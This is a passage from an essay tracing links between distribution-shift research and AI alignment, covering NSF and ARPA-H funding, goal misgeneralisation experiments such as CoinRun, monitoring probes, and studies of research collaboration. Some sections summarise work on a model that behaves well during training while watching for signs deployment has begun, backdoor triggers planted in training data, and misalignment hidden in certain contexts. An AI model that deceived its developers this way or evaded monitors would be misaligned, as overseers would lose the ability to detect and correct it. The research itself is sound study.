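The post *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, written for readers interested in AI risk, announced the call "after a year of negotiation" and described Open Philanthropy's support as essential. It said the call excluded research with high "capabilities externalities", Hendrycks and Mazeika's term. One commenter objected that the rule was narrower, excluding projects that made systems safer only by making them more competent at standard tasks. The commenter said it might still admit work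 that helped a model understand its own situation, which could also make the model more dangerous. This reading fits NSF's wording better than the post's does.

Another commenter cited an estimate that the world had spent $10 million to $50 million on AI safety in 2020, and concluded that the $20 million was worth about a year of global funding. That somewhat exaggerates the programme's size, since projects could last up to four years. But the comparison helps explain why people worried about long-term risk cared about a programme that never mentioned it. NSF could also make the subject respectable among academics in a way that a private foundation could not.

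NSF's partners had some reason to worry about how it would spend the money. NSF managed the peer review and chose the winners, while the partners could only observe and read the reviews, without the reviewers' names. In *How high quality do you think the grants the NSF will make*, a comment on an earlier NSF request for ideas, the writer is pessimistic about the quality of such grants, saying that AI safety already had more money than good applicants and that its existing funders used well-connected experts to choose projects. On that view, new funding would help only if it brought in new people, which a call aimed at ordinary computer scientists might do.

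NSF announced the first round in October 2023, with $10.9 million for 11 projects. The project summaries can be grouped by main topic, though some fit more than one.

| Main topic | Awards | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data or conditions unlike those in training | 2 | Detecting unfamiliar data; power systems under distribution shift |
| Robots, vehicles and other autonomous systems | 5 | Stress tests for self-driving software; a monitor that can intervene |
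| Reinforcement learning with safety guarantees | 2 | Learning by trial and error within set limits |
| Generative AI | 2 | Checks and fail-safes for systems like ChatGPT |

Only two projects are mainly about distribution shift, although most of the five on autonomous systems deal with unexpected or uncertain conditions. A third project, "Safe Distributional-Reinforcement Learning-Enabled Systems", has a similar-sounding title, but distributional reinforcement learning means predicting the whole range of results an action might have, instead of only the average, and doesn't require the data to change.

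None of the 11 summaries mentions a medical system, although NSF named healthcare first when it explained why safety mattered. Hospital failures may have made the case for safety research easier to accept, but most of this money went to robotics and control. Only one summary, for a UCLA and University of Illinois project on programs that generate sequences, mentions aligning AI with human values. A Harvard project on generative AI has "Near and Long Term" in its title.

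The researchers' institutions also presented the work in practical terms. In *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, Mallon (2023) introduces one of the University of Pennsylvania's awards by describing how widely available AI products had become since ChatGPT appeared. That award was for systems that balance the risk of exploring an unknown environment against the value of what they learn there.

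NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* programme no longer accepts proposals. Its second and last deadline was in January 2024, and NSF now marks the programme's page as archived. Some of the research continues, judging by GrantEngine's copy of an NSF record for a project that tests small self-driving cars. The record gives a date in July 2027, presumably when the award ends, and credits a partnership between NSF and Open Philanthropy.

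The programme could still connect the two fields through its meetings. NSF required the leaders of funded projects to attend one every year and encouraged their students to come. A specialist in power systems would likely meet someone working on the long-term safety of generative AI there, though they would not necessarily collaborate.

### Paying for reliable hospital models

The US government also paid for research on distribution shift for purely medical reasons. In August 2024 ARPA-H, its agency for ambitious health research, launched a programme to detect and correct declines in the accuracy of clinical AI. ARPA-H's *PRECISE-AI* attributes these declines to changes in patients, clinical practice, computer systems, and scanners and other sources of data. Finlayson and colleagues had listed much the same causes for doctors in 2021.

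ARPA-H said the programme would detect tools that were "out of alignment" with their training data. The phrase means that the patients a tool is now used on no longer resemble those in its training data, and it is unrelated to AI alignment research.

ARPA-H based its argument on the growing use of medical AI. The Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 950 devices that use it, after a tenfold increase between 2018 and 2023. But ARPA-H did not cite the sepsis model, the Thai clinics or any other named failure. It said that research suggests models may lose accuracy, and that a model may already have caused a misdiagnosis by the time a doctor notices. The argument is reasonable, but it describes a possible harm without estimating how often it happens.

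ARPA-H also claims that no clinical AI models receive regular testing during use, which is too sweeping. Dutta and colleagues' weekly results for Epic's sepsis model cover the months before the announcement, though they come from a study rather than routine testing. A fairer claim would be that few hospitals test their models routinely and that no rule requires them to.

The programme's researchers are to do five things: establish each patient's true diagnosis as well as the records allow, monitor and correct models, explain a model's uncertainty to doctors, share data between hospitals, and have an independent team check the results. They need to establish the diagnoses because clinical data usually come without correct ones.

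ARPA-H's *PRECISE-AI Frequently Asked Questions* lists the time between a harmful change in the data and its detection as one of the programme's measures. Suppose a hospital replaces a scanner and a monitor raises the alarm 28 days later. At 50 scans a day, the model has read 1,400 scans before anyone is warned. If doctors need six weeks to confirm a diagnosis, a monitor that relies on confirmed diagnoses can't detect the change that quickly, so researchers may have to use earlier, less certain evidence.

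ARPA-H wants tools that can correct a model without human oversight, to spare staff the work. This is its biggest difference in aims from the 2016 agenda, which proposed that an uncertain system ask a person for help or act cautiously. Automatic correction could also go wrong if the model's own alerts have distorted the records, as sepsis alerts can. A model retrained on those records would learn that its false alarms were right. The independent checks might catch this, and the programme also plans to notify doctors, developers and regulators when performance declines.

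Research!America's *ARPA-H Initiatives at a Glance* (2026) lists PRECISE-AI, ARPA-H's programme for detecting and repairing faulty models, as still active in June 2026. It also shows that the agency had cancelled INDEX, which was meant to give developers access to more diverse and representative medical images. Researchers who studied the failed chest X-ray models had mostly recommended better data of this kind, so INDEX might have prevented some of the faults that PRECISE-AI was meant to detect and repair.

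ARPA-H has since moved on to systems that do more than classify images. It plans to invest $62 million in ADVOCATE, a programme for AI that would answer patients' questions about their hearts at any time of day (Hughes, 2026, *ARPA-H to invest $62M to build agentic AI agent for heart care*). ARPA-H has hired a laboratory at Johns Hopkins University to evaluate it independently, and an official at the Food and Drug Administration linked the programme to continuous monitoring of autonomous clinical AI. Here, too, the monitoring is meant to check that patients are safe and that the treatment works.

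These programmes weaken the idea that reliability research needed funders worried about catastrophe. A health agency will pay for research on how models handle changing data because patients might be harmed, as one would expect from the near-term framing. But the programmes don't show that this money helps alignment, since nobody at ARPA-H had to consider whether the methods would work on far more capable systems.

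### What the grants can and cannot show

By late 2025, when it became Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy was also paying for other kinds of research at Stanford. It lists $2,937,000 for a benchmark of how well language model agents can carry out cyberattacks and other security tasks, and $880,000 for a project on whether such agents can generate research ideas. Both measure what systems can do, while WILDS measured how much worse they perform on new data. These grants fit the advice in *Safetywashing* to concentrate on problems that greater capability alone won't solve, but two grants are too few to show that the funder had lost interest in distribution shift.

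The effect of the earlier grants is also hard to judge. Liang might have worked on robustness anyway, with money from NSF or industry, and Open Philanthropy chose him partly because he already shared its concerns. If his students later moved into alignment, the grant might have led them there, or they might have joined his group because they were already interested. A fair test would compare them with similar students whose supervisors had no such grant, but Open Philanthropy picked its researchers deliberately, so there is no obvious comparison group.

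Grant announcements are also limited as evidence because funders usually write them before the research begins. They record what the funder hoped for and what the researcher agreed to try. They can't show whether a method developed for hospital scans ever helped anyone control a more capable system. To find that out, we have to look at what alignment researchers did with the idea of distribution shift.

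## Goal misgeneralisation as distribution shift in alignment research

Alignment researchers have closely studied one kind of failure under distribution shift, which they call goal misgeneralisation. A trained agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. The best-known example, from a video game, resembles the pneumonia model that could use a patient's hospital as a shortcut, so it is a good place to check whether ideas passed between the two fields.

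### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to train agents to play the game CoinRun. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. The CoinRun character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which gives 10 points and ends the level. Schulman, who co-wrote the 2016 agenda, had helped build the game to test how well agents generalise. A computer generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them.

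Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The reward was correct throughout, since only the coin earned points, but during training the agents had earned exactly as much by running to the right as by seeking the coin.

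An agent that ignores the coin will often hit it by accident, so the score alone can mislead. Stuart Armstrong and colleagues repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* (2023). Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent, and they thought the difference might only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues tested an agent on levels where the coin was invisible, and it scored almost the same as when it could see the coin. In the original experiment, however, Langosco's agents missed the coin less often than the researchers would expect if it had been invisible, so the agents may have had a weak tendency to go for it.

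Varying the coin's position in training mostly solved the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at seeking it, and more variation helped further. If an agent that always runs right picked up 55.5% of randomly placed coins by accident, it would get the coin in 99.1% of those training levels (0.98 + 0.02 × 0.555), so its average reward would be less than 1% below that of a perfect coin-seeker. A developer could easily overlook that difference, but it was enough to change what the agents learned. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere.

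Goal misgeneralisation was harder to fix in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it still went to that corner when they moved the cheese. They then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, but the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large.

In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It usually chose the gem, 89% of the time in one count. This is a failure only if the designers cared more about shape than colour, and the agent could not have learned from its training which they preferred.

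### Deciding whether an agent has a goal

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by comparing two explanations of an agent's path. The agent may be seeking some goal, or it may be following fixed rules for moving in response to what it sees. It has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward but its path is more probable under the goal-seeking explanation.

They tested the definition on hand-written paths in a small grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that the agent was seeking a goal when the path led to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 when the path wandered at random after a change of starting point. The definition therefore works in a simple case, but the calculation soon becomes impossible in larger environments, and they did not apply it to CoinRun.

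Shah and colleagues offer a broader definition that covers any learning system. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model in a new setting meets three conditions:

- It is still capable of the intended task, in the sense that a little extra training or a better prompt would get it to do the task well.
- Its behaviour does not fit the intended goal.
- Its behaviour does fit some other goal that also fitted its behaviour in training.

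The model need not contain any representation of a goal or want anything. The first condition excludes a model that has simply stopped working.

One of their agents collected apples while avoiding monsters, and could pick up shields for protection. It trained in 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters early, then kept collecting shields it no longer needed. Training on 100-step episodes solved this. In another test, a language model saw ten worked arithmetic examples, each with two unknown values to ask about. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked what 6 was before answering.

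In the most striking case, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. It had trained alongside an expert bot and learned to follow it. When the researchers substituted a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent kept following even though it could observe its own penalties, and it scored far worse than an agent moving at random. Nobody had set out to produce this behaviour, but Shah and colleagues designed many of their other examples to show goal misgeneralisation, and they acknowledge that such examples reveal little about how common it is.

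### The coin and the hospital compared

The CoinRun agent and the pneumonia model by Zech and colleagues failed for similar reasons.

| | Pneumonia model | CoinRun agent |
|---|---|---|
| Intended rule | Find pneumonia | Reach the coin |
| Rival rule | Recognise the hospital | Run to the right |
| Why training favours or permits the rival | Pneumonia in 34.2% of patients at one hospital and 1.2% at the other | Coin at the right end of every level |
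| Test | Patients from a third source | Coin in a random place |
| Result | AUC falls from 0.931 to 0.815 | Agent runs past the coin |
| How to separate the rules | Equal pneumonia rates at both hospitals | Random coins in some levels |

In both cases, the training data did not steer the model away from the rival rule, and a test set from the same source would not have revealed the problem. Both groups of researchers used a similar remedy, changing the data to break the link between the two rules.

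But recognising the hospital raised the pneumonia model's training score, whereas in CoinRun the two rules scored equally well and the agent learned the one that was apparently easier. The CoinRun case is closer to what D'Amour and colleagues call underspecification, a connection Langosco and colleagues also make.

In an appendix, Shah and colleagues draw the comparison with medicine themselves, suggesting that Zech's model can be interpreted as having the goal "detect hospital" rather than "detect pneumonia". They apply a similar interpretation to skin-lesion classifiers that responded to rulers or surgical marks in the image, and to a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow behind them.

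The pneumonia model fits this description poorly, because it could still pick out pneumonia cases within Mount Sinai, where recognising the hospital doesn't help. For their main examples, Shah and colleagues looked for models that performed nearly perfectly at some other task, and nobody has shown that the pneumonia model did. The CoinRun agent fits better, because running to the right explains most of what it did.

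### Whether "goal" adds anything to "shortcut"

If recognising snow counts as a goal, "goal" seems to mean no more than the rule a model has learned. A sceptic could then say that alignment researchers have given the shortcut a more sinister name. Langosco and colleagues concede part of this, saying that goals and capabilities are hard to separate in a model that only labels data, and they limit their definition to agents.

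They think the distinction matters for agents because competence makes the wrong goal more dangerous. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) give an example of an incompetent failure in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. They trained two kinds of agent to cross a small grid without falling into lava, then moved the safe crossing by one cell. Agents gained 50 points for reaching the goal and lost one for each step, but the two kinds averaged −72.5 and −78.5 in the new layout. Some ran straight at the lava and others bumped into the same wall until time ran out. An agent like this can cause accidents, but one that pursues the wrong goal competently can use its skills to reach far worse situations, as the agent that followed the misleading bot did.

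Like an agent, a classifier that relies on a shortcut can be systematically wrong and score worse than chance. The imaginary predictor from the chest X-ray section, which scores patients only by their hospital, had an AUC of 0.76. If the two hospitals' pneumonia rates were swapped, its AUC would fall to 0.24.

The better argument is that an agent's actions affect what happens next. When a model misreads an X-ray, the error usually doesn't affect the next X-ray, and a doctor may catch it. An agent can take many steps towards the wrong result and get around obstacles on the way, including, in principle, people who try to stop it.

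CoinRun also provides some evidence that describing an agent's goal can explain more of its behaviour than finding a shortcut can. The agents had two parts, an actor that chose moves and a critic that predicted future reward. Langosco and colleagues showed the critic 950 images and found that it predicted high reward near the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. This shortcut is like using a hospital's marker to predict pneumonia. They then made the wall at the end passable. The critic gave its highest scores to positions in front of the wall, but the actor ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. Anyone who knew only the critic's shortcut would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop.

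Researchers also worry that the usual remedies could backfire. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans by predicting the results of its actions and scoring them. Improving its predictions helps if they are poor in a new setting, but if its scoring is biased, better predictions make it more effective at pursuing the wrong goal. Some robustness methods improve the goal itself, as placing the coins at random did, so a developer should find out which part has failed before trying to improve the agent.

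Leike and colleagues had given robustness problems lower priority than badly specified rewards. They reasoned that any agent has an incentive to become more robust, because robustness brings more reward, whereas a faulty reward gives it no reason to correct the fault. Goal misgeneralisation weakens this argument. The agent that followed the misleading bot had learned from rewards, but it did not change its behaviour when they turned negative. It wasn't being retrained at the time, though, and further training might have corrected it.

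Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, raise a possibility that has no counterpart in hospital AI systems. A capable system might learn the wrong objective and understand that its developers will change it if it misbehaves. It could then behave well throughout training and watch for distribution shift as a sign that training has ended and it can pursue that objective.

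Removing every difference between training and use would be impractical. The system could notice that it had been running for longer, or that someone had factorised a number that was too large to factorise during training. Importance weighting and similar corrections don't address this, because they are designed for models that respond to a change in the data without looking for one. But Hubinger and colleagues describe their work as speculative, and the coin-seeking experiments involve no deception. The experiments show that a correct reward can produce the wrong goal. The case for catastrophe depends on further assumptions about what more capable systems would do.

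### Where the idea came from

The references in these four papers show how much they drew on medicine and on mainstream research into distribution shift.

| Paper | Medical failures cited | Main distribution-shift sources |
|---|---|---|
| Leike and colleagues, 2017 | None | The 2009 book on dataset shift |
| Hubinger and colleagues, 2019 | None | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* |
| Langosco and colleagues, 2021 | None | Work on shortcuts, underspecification, corrupted images, wildlife cameras and invariant risk minimisation |
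| Shah and colleagues, 2022 | Pneumonia and skin lesions | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and work on underspecification |

The 2017 paper does not mention hospitals, but this means little because Zech's study had not yet appeared. That study was out by 2019, yet none of the 35 references in Hubinger and colleagues' paper is about a medical system. None of the four papers cites WILDS. The first two predate it, but Langosco's paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2022, a year after WILDS appeared there.

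Langosco and colleagues trace the concern to informal writing from 2016 by Yudkowsky and Christiano, and to an analogy with evolution. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, but people care more about things like food and love, which used to go together with having descendants. They took the idea for the maze with the cheese from a post by Hubinger on the AI Alignment Forum, and the test with keys and chests from another post there. So alignment researchers came up with the problem and some of the experiments without needing the example of a failed hospital model.

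Leike and colleagues say they chose their problems with very powerful future agents in mind, and they describe this work as complementary to making today's systems safe. They adopted the definition of distribution shift from mainstream statistics and machine learning, but not the near-term argument for studying it.

Langosco and colleagues had closer ties to the mainstream. They cite a 2018 paper on wildlife cameras by Sara Beery, who later co-wrote WILDS, and the review of shortcuts by Geirhos and colleagues, which discusses the pneumonia model. David Krueger, who joined the project after its first public version, had helped develop risk extrapolation, which has much the same aim as invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method tested in WILDS. Langosco and colleagues suggest that such methods might help an agent learn the true cause of its reward, but they didn't test this, which would have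 been worth doing given how IRM performed in WILDS.

Shah and colleagues make the clearest use of medical cases in this line of alignment research, but mostly in an appendix, as further examples of a problem they had already defined and demonstrated. Their argument does not depend on these examples. The main text refers to them once, to argue that designers often fail to include the right variety in training data, even for image classification. The medical evidence is useful there because it suggests that the remedy that worked in CoinRun will be harder to apply when nobody knows which feature to vary.

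CoinRun has since become as familiar in alignment research as the pneumonia study is in distribution-shift research. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the coin to explain how an AI could acquire a harmful goal even if its designers specified the right one.

### Methods for preventing it

In Armstrong's approach, which he calls concept extrapolation, a system should extend what it learned in training to new situations in the way its designers intended. He and his colleagues let a *CoinRun* agent continue learning in the test levels without any information about rewards there, and report that it learned the correct goal. A hospital with many new scans but no diagnoses for them is in a similar position, and distribution-shift researchers have worked on the same problem, which they call unsupervised domain adaptation.

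*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) comes closer to the methods in WILDS. It defines the shift using "distinguishing" levels, on which the intended goal and the rival goal lead to different results. These levels make up a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the deployment levels. The risk of goal misgeneralisation is greatest when α is near zero and β is near one.

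Suppose one agent seeks the coin a little clumsily and gets 95% of the possible reward on every level. Another always runs to the right, and gets all the reward when the coin is at the end and none when it isn't. Regret is the difference between the best possible reward on a level and the reward the agent gets.

| | Seeks the coin | Runs right |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward in training (α = 1%) | 95% | 99% |
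| Average reward in use (β = 90%) | 95% | 10% |
| Largest regret on any level | 5% | 100% |

Ordinary training favours the agent that runs right, whereas minimax regret, which makes the largest regret as small as possible, favours the one that seeks the coin. Liang's proposal to the Future of Life Institute used the same kind of worst-case reasoning, as does Group DRO, one of the methods tested in WILDS. Minimax regret also shares their weakness, because if the designers never include a level with the coin somewhere other than the right-hand end, the two agents score equally well or the one that runs right scores better.

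### Language models and their monitors

Companies train language models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, but the training can't cover every situation the models will meet. Shah and colleagues discuss an early example, in which OpenAI's InstructGPT gave advice on shoplifting despite training meant to make it helpful, truthful and harmless. They speculate that few of its training examples were harmful requests, so it learned to be informative in general. But the people who rated its answers were told to put helpfulness first, and they may have rewarded answers like this one. In that case the model did what its training encouraged, and the failure wasn't goal misgeneralisation. We can't tell from the answer alone which explanation is right.

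A more controlled approach is to build a model that is known to generalise badly. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026), researchers at the University of Cambridge and MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, first taught language models to imitate a mixture of policies, each of which varies its behaviour with the kind of task. They then trained the models on one kind of task with reinforcement learning.

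Suppose two policies each produce half of a model's behaviour. One answers questions correctly only when they begin with phrase A, and the other only when they begin with phrase B, so the model initially scores 50% with either phrase. Training on questions with phrase A favours the first policy until it produces all the behaviour, and the score with phrase B falls to zero. The researchers observed this fall even though the questions were identical apart from the phrase. Successful training in one setting can therefore destroy performance in another, but the result doesn't show how often this happens in commercial models, because the researchers had built the conflicting policies into theirs.

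Developers also use monitors, which are classifiers that flag unsafe behaviour. One kind, called a probe, reads a language model's internal activity as it runs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitors for Google's language model, reports that probes struggle with long inputs and multi-turn conversations. It treats this as ordinary distribution shift and notes that such inputs are also hard for language models themselves.

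A probe that depends on a model's internal activity may therefore become unreliable on the same inputs as the model. The three classifiers in the section on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* have the same problem, since their agreement means little if one change misleads them all. This risk also makes monitoring a natural use for reliability research. A monitor is a classifier, like the pneumonia model, so developers can test it on unfamiliar kinds of data and measure the drop in performance without deciding whether it has a goal. The paper on Gemini's probes connects its results to this research by citing work on dataset bias from 2007 and 2011, which predates both the hospital failures and the 2016 agenda.

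Alignment research also draws on more recent work on distribution shift. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), about the characters that language models take on, cites a study of how closely performance on new data follows performance on familiar data. Koh, Sagawa and Liang, who worked on WILDS, co-wrote that study with others. The 2026 paper also cites research on how to retrain a model for new data, and on how retraining can make a model worse on unfamiliar data. This research is directly relevant to safety training, which is a form of retraining. Another cited paper, by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), describes how common interventions can hide misalignment so that it appears only in certain contexts. A safety test that missed those contexts would give a reassuring result, as a test at the original hospital did for the pneumonia model.

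## Whether reliability and alignment researchers came to work together

Citations show that some alignment researchers have read work on distribution shift. Co-authored papers would be stronger evidence of a connection, because co-authors have to agree on a problem and a method. Several groups have counted papers and authors to see how AI safety research is organised. Most wanted to know how separate safety researchers are from AI ethics researchers, who study unfair treatment, accountability and other social effects of AI. None measured how separate reliability research is from alignment, but their counts provide some indirect evidence about it.

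### Who writes papers with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model discard papers that were mainly about something else. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They counted a paper or author as mixed if the matching terms came from both lists.

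| | Safety only | Ethics only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 (44.6%) | 2,959 (45.9%) | 609 (9.5%) |
| Authors with at least two papers | 1,233 (27.0%) | 1,003 (22.0%) | 2,328 (51.0%) |

They then linked authors who had written a paper together, leaving out those with only one paper in the collection. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were within one camp. The figure was 73.5% for collaborations involving a safety researcher and 68.2% for those involving an ethics researcher.

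These percentages are consistent if, for every 100 links between two safety researchers, there were about 77 between two ethics researchers and 36 between the camps (177 of 213 is 83.1%). These counts seem to have no separate category for links to mixed authors, who make up half of the network. Roytburg and Miller apparently either omitted those links or assigned each mixed author to a side. If they omitted them, the 83.1% excludes the people most likely to connect the two camps. Even so, the separation is real, because random pairing with the same numbers of links would put only about half of them within a camp.

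Roytburg and Miller's claim that the connection between the camps is fragile has less support. The abstract says 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the bridging connections, but the corresponding result in the body of the paper is about authors. The best-connected 5% of authors are on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, because a few prolific people connect the whole network, whichever camp they belong to.

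They also measured the share of author pairs connected by a chain of at most five collaborations. It was 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers, 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers and 16.9% for mixed pairs. The figure for mixed pairs is below the 21.5% they expected by chance, but ethics researchers were still slightly better connected to safety researchers than to one another.

None of this shows whether reliability researchers work with alignment researchers, because the study counts both as safety researchers. Its safety terms include "distributional shift", "out-of-distribution" and "AI robustness", alongside "loss of control", "AI deception" and "existential risk". It therefore groups someone who builds benchmarks like WILDS with someone who writes about AI systems seeking power, even if they have never heard of each other.

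Papers about hospital models fit the categories badly. "AI in healthcare" is an ethics term, so a paper about a diagnostic model that fails on out-of-distribution scans could count as mixed and appear to connect safety with ethics. It could also be excluded, because the language model was instructed to leave out papers that merely apply AI to another field. The medical term "dataset shift" is not on either list, and the collection contains no medical journals.

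A study could answer the question by collecting papers on distribution shift and alignment and having people label each by its problem and stated motive. It would need to include medical journals, as well as the preprints and forum posts where much alignment research appears. The researchers could then count collaborations between the two groups and compare that count with the counts they get after shuffling the labels, as Roytburg and Miller did.

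To find out whether the near-term argument recruited anyone, they would also have to follow people over time. Finding that 4% of those who published on distribution shift before 2020 later wrote about alignment, for example, would mean little if 4% of people working on image compression did the same. Even a higher rate could reflect earlier interests, as with Liang's students, so the researchers would have to ask people why they moved to alignment.

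### What the literature reviews counted

Reviewers of AI safety research have also grouped distribution shift and alignment together. For *AI safety* (2020), Juric, Sandic and Brcic searched publication databases for work from 1985 to 2019, adjusting their search terms until about 90% of the results were relevant. They classed distribution shift as a robustness problem within technical AI safety. It was one of the smaller topics, along with reward hacking and interruptibility (whether people can stop a system while it is running), but they expected all three to grow.

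Juric and colleagues attributed much of the field's growth to near-term applications in areas such as transport and medicine. Reward hacking and interruptibility, which are longer-term concerns, received less attention. The low count for distribution shift may partly reflect the search terms, since statisticians and medical researchers had their own names for the problem. Juric and colleagues noted that much interesting safety research appeared only in preprints, blog posts and comments, and that MIRI had decided not to publish most of its work. They thought this made people more likely to reinvent one another's ideas.

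*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), a later review, gives more weight to the common heading. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases in November 2023 for papers that combined a term for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers connected to 11 influential works, including the 2016 agenda by Amodei and colleagues. They kept 383 of the 2,783 candidates and sorted them by the risk each addressed.

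| Rank by number of papers | Risk | Example of the research |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Noise and outliers | Detecting unfamiliar inputs; testing models on corrupted images |
| 2 | Lack of monitoring | Interpreting what a network has learned |
| 3 | System misspecification | Removing data from a trained model |
| 4 | Lack of control enforcement | Training language models with human feedback |
| 5 | Unsafe exploration | Benchmarks for agents that learn by trial and error |
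| 6 | Adversarial attacks | Training models to resist misleading inputs |
| 7 | Non-stationary distributions | Training a model to ignore which source its data came from |
| 8 | Undesirable behaviour | Agents that resist correction or rewrite their own code |

Distribution shift appears in the top row as well as the seventh, because detecting unfamiliar inputs and coping with corrupted images are also responses to a change in the data. Counting only the seventh row makes it look like a minor subject. Alignment is similarly scattered, with misaligned goals in the fourth row and existential risk in the eighth.

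Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues older engineering work on safety, and that people shouldn't equate it with preventing extinction. They argue that equating the two could exclude researchers with other motives and make people who reject the predictions of catastrophe resist safety measures. Hendrycks had played down existential risk in 2021 for a similar reason, but he hoped to draw researchers towards working on it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh want the field to accept researchers with other motives, while leaving room for work on preventing extinction.

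The review's method made it likely to find a broad field. A search for "robust" will find many papers by people who have never thought about superintelligence, and the review left out the online forums where alignment researchers discuss their work. It also excluded papers whose contribution was specific to one application, which would probably have removed most of the hospital studies. The review shows that reliability and alignment fit under one definition of safety, but it does not show that researchers in the two areas read each other's papers.

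*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), a larger study, did examine whether papers engage with the other camp, though the camps were again safety and ethics. It covered 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 on safety. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engaged with the other field, and from 1 to 4 on how far it combined the two fields' ideas. Of all the papers, 95.4% scored below 3 on both.

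| Type of paper | Engages with the other field | Combines the fields' ideas | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Little | Substantially | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Substantially | Substantially | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Substantially | Little | 32 |

The researchers call the remaining papers disengaged and describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but the scores can't show whether it was deliberate. A paper about recognising stop signs, for example, may have no reason to discuss social justice. The scores are also somewhat uncertain, because the researchers' ratings agreed only moderately with the model's until the researchers read the model's reasons and revised some of their ratings.

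None of the 59 bridging papers addressed robustness and resistance to attack, which is the result most relevant to reliability research. About 20% of the disengaged papers did, and at that rate we would expect about 12 of the bridging papers to do so. Bridging papers usually connected the two fields through work on values. A quarter of them dealt with learning what people want, compared with a tenth of the disengaged papers.

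Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that safety and ethics researchers both study distribution shift. Safety researchers mostly ask how much worse a model performs on new data, and ethics researchers ask whether it stays fair. A model that reads chest X-rays less accurately for women at a new hospital raises both questions. But the bridging papers Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh identified did not address robustness, which is disappointing for anyone who hoped that failures in use would give the two fields a common problem.

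### Connecting the methods

*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods, treats distribution shift and AI safety as two research communities and tries to connect them by looking for cases where both are solving the same mathematical problem.

Their best example is a backdoor attack, in which someone adds a small pattern, or trigger, to some of the training images and gives them all the same label. Suppose an attacker puts a small square on 100 scans and labels them all "healthy". In the training data, a scan with the square has a 100% chance of being labelled healthy. In a hospital where 30% of patients have a tumour, the square is unrelated to whether a patient has one, so a scan with the square has only a 70% chance of being healthy. A model that has learned to rely on the square will miss tumours in scans that have it.

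A backdoor trigger has the same form as a shortcut such as the metal marker on a chest X-ray, except that an attacker planted it. Liu and colleagues report that research on backdoors has remained largely separate from research on accidental shortcuts. They suggest that methods for finding triggers, such as looking for unusual activity inside the network, could also find shortcuts. Methods that train a model to ignore unreliable features might also protect it from attackers.

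The same approach connects distribution shift with fairness. Some distribution-shift methods aim for a model that has the same sensitivity and specificity at every hospital. Requiring this across races instead of hospitals gives equalised odds, a standard definition of fairness.

Backdoors are also relevant to alignment, because a model with a hidden trigger behaves well until it encounters a particular cue. Hubinger and colleagues had raised a similar worry in 2019 about a system that behaves well until it recognises that training has ended. But in a backdoor attack a person chooses the cue and the model needs no aims of its own, so a defence against backdoors might not work on a system that chooses when to misbehave.

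Liu and colleagues define safety broadly, as security, fairness, trustworthiness and "democracy", by which they mean wider access to AI research. Such a broad definition makes connections easier to find. The link with democracy, through methods for training on less data, has little to do with controlling very capable systems.

In 2025, writers on distribution shift still used the near-term argument. They mentioned errors in clinical systems and malfunctions in self-driving cars near the start, followed by language models that produce inappropriate content on unfamiliar inputs despite efforts to align them. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues had only an imaginary cleaning robot to illustrate most of their problems, whereas these later writers could cite failures of alignment training in the same paragraph as failures in medicine.

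### What researchers say about collaboration

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 to learn why the field does so little research with human participants. They also asked about collaboration. The 32 technical researchers collaborated across disciplines significantly less often than those who studied governance or the social effects of AI.

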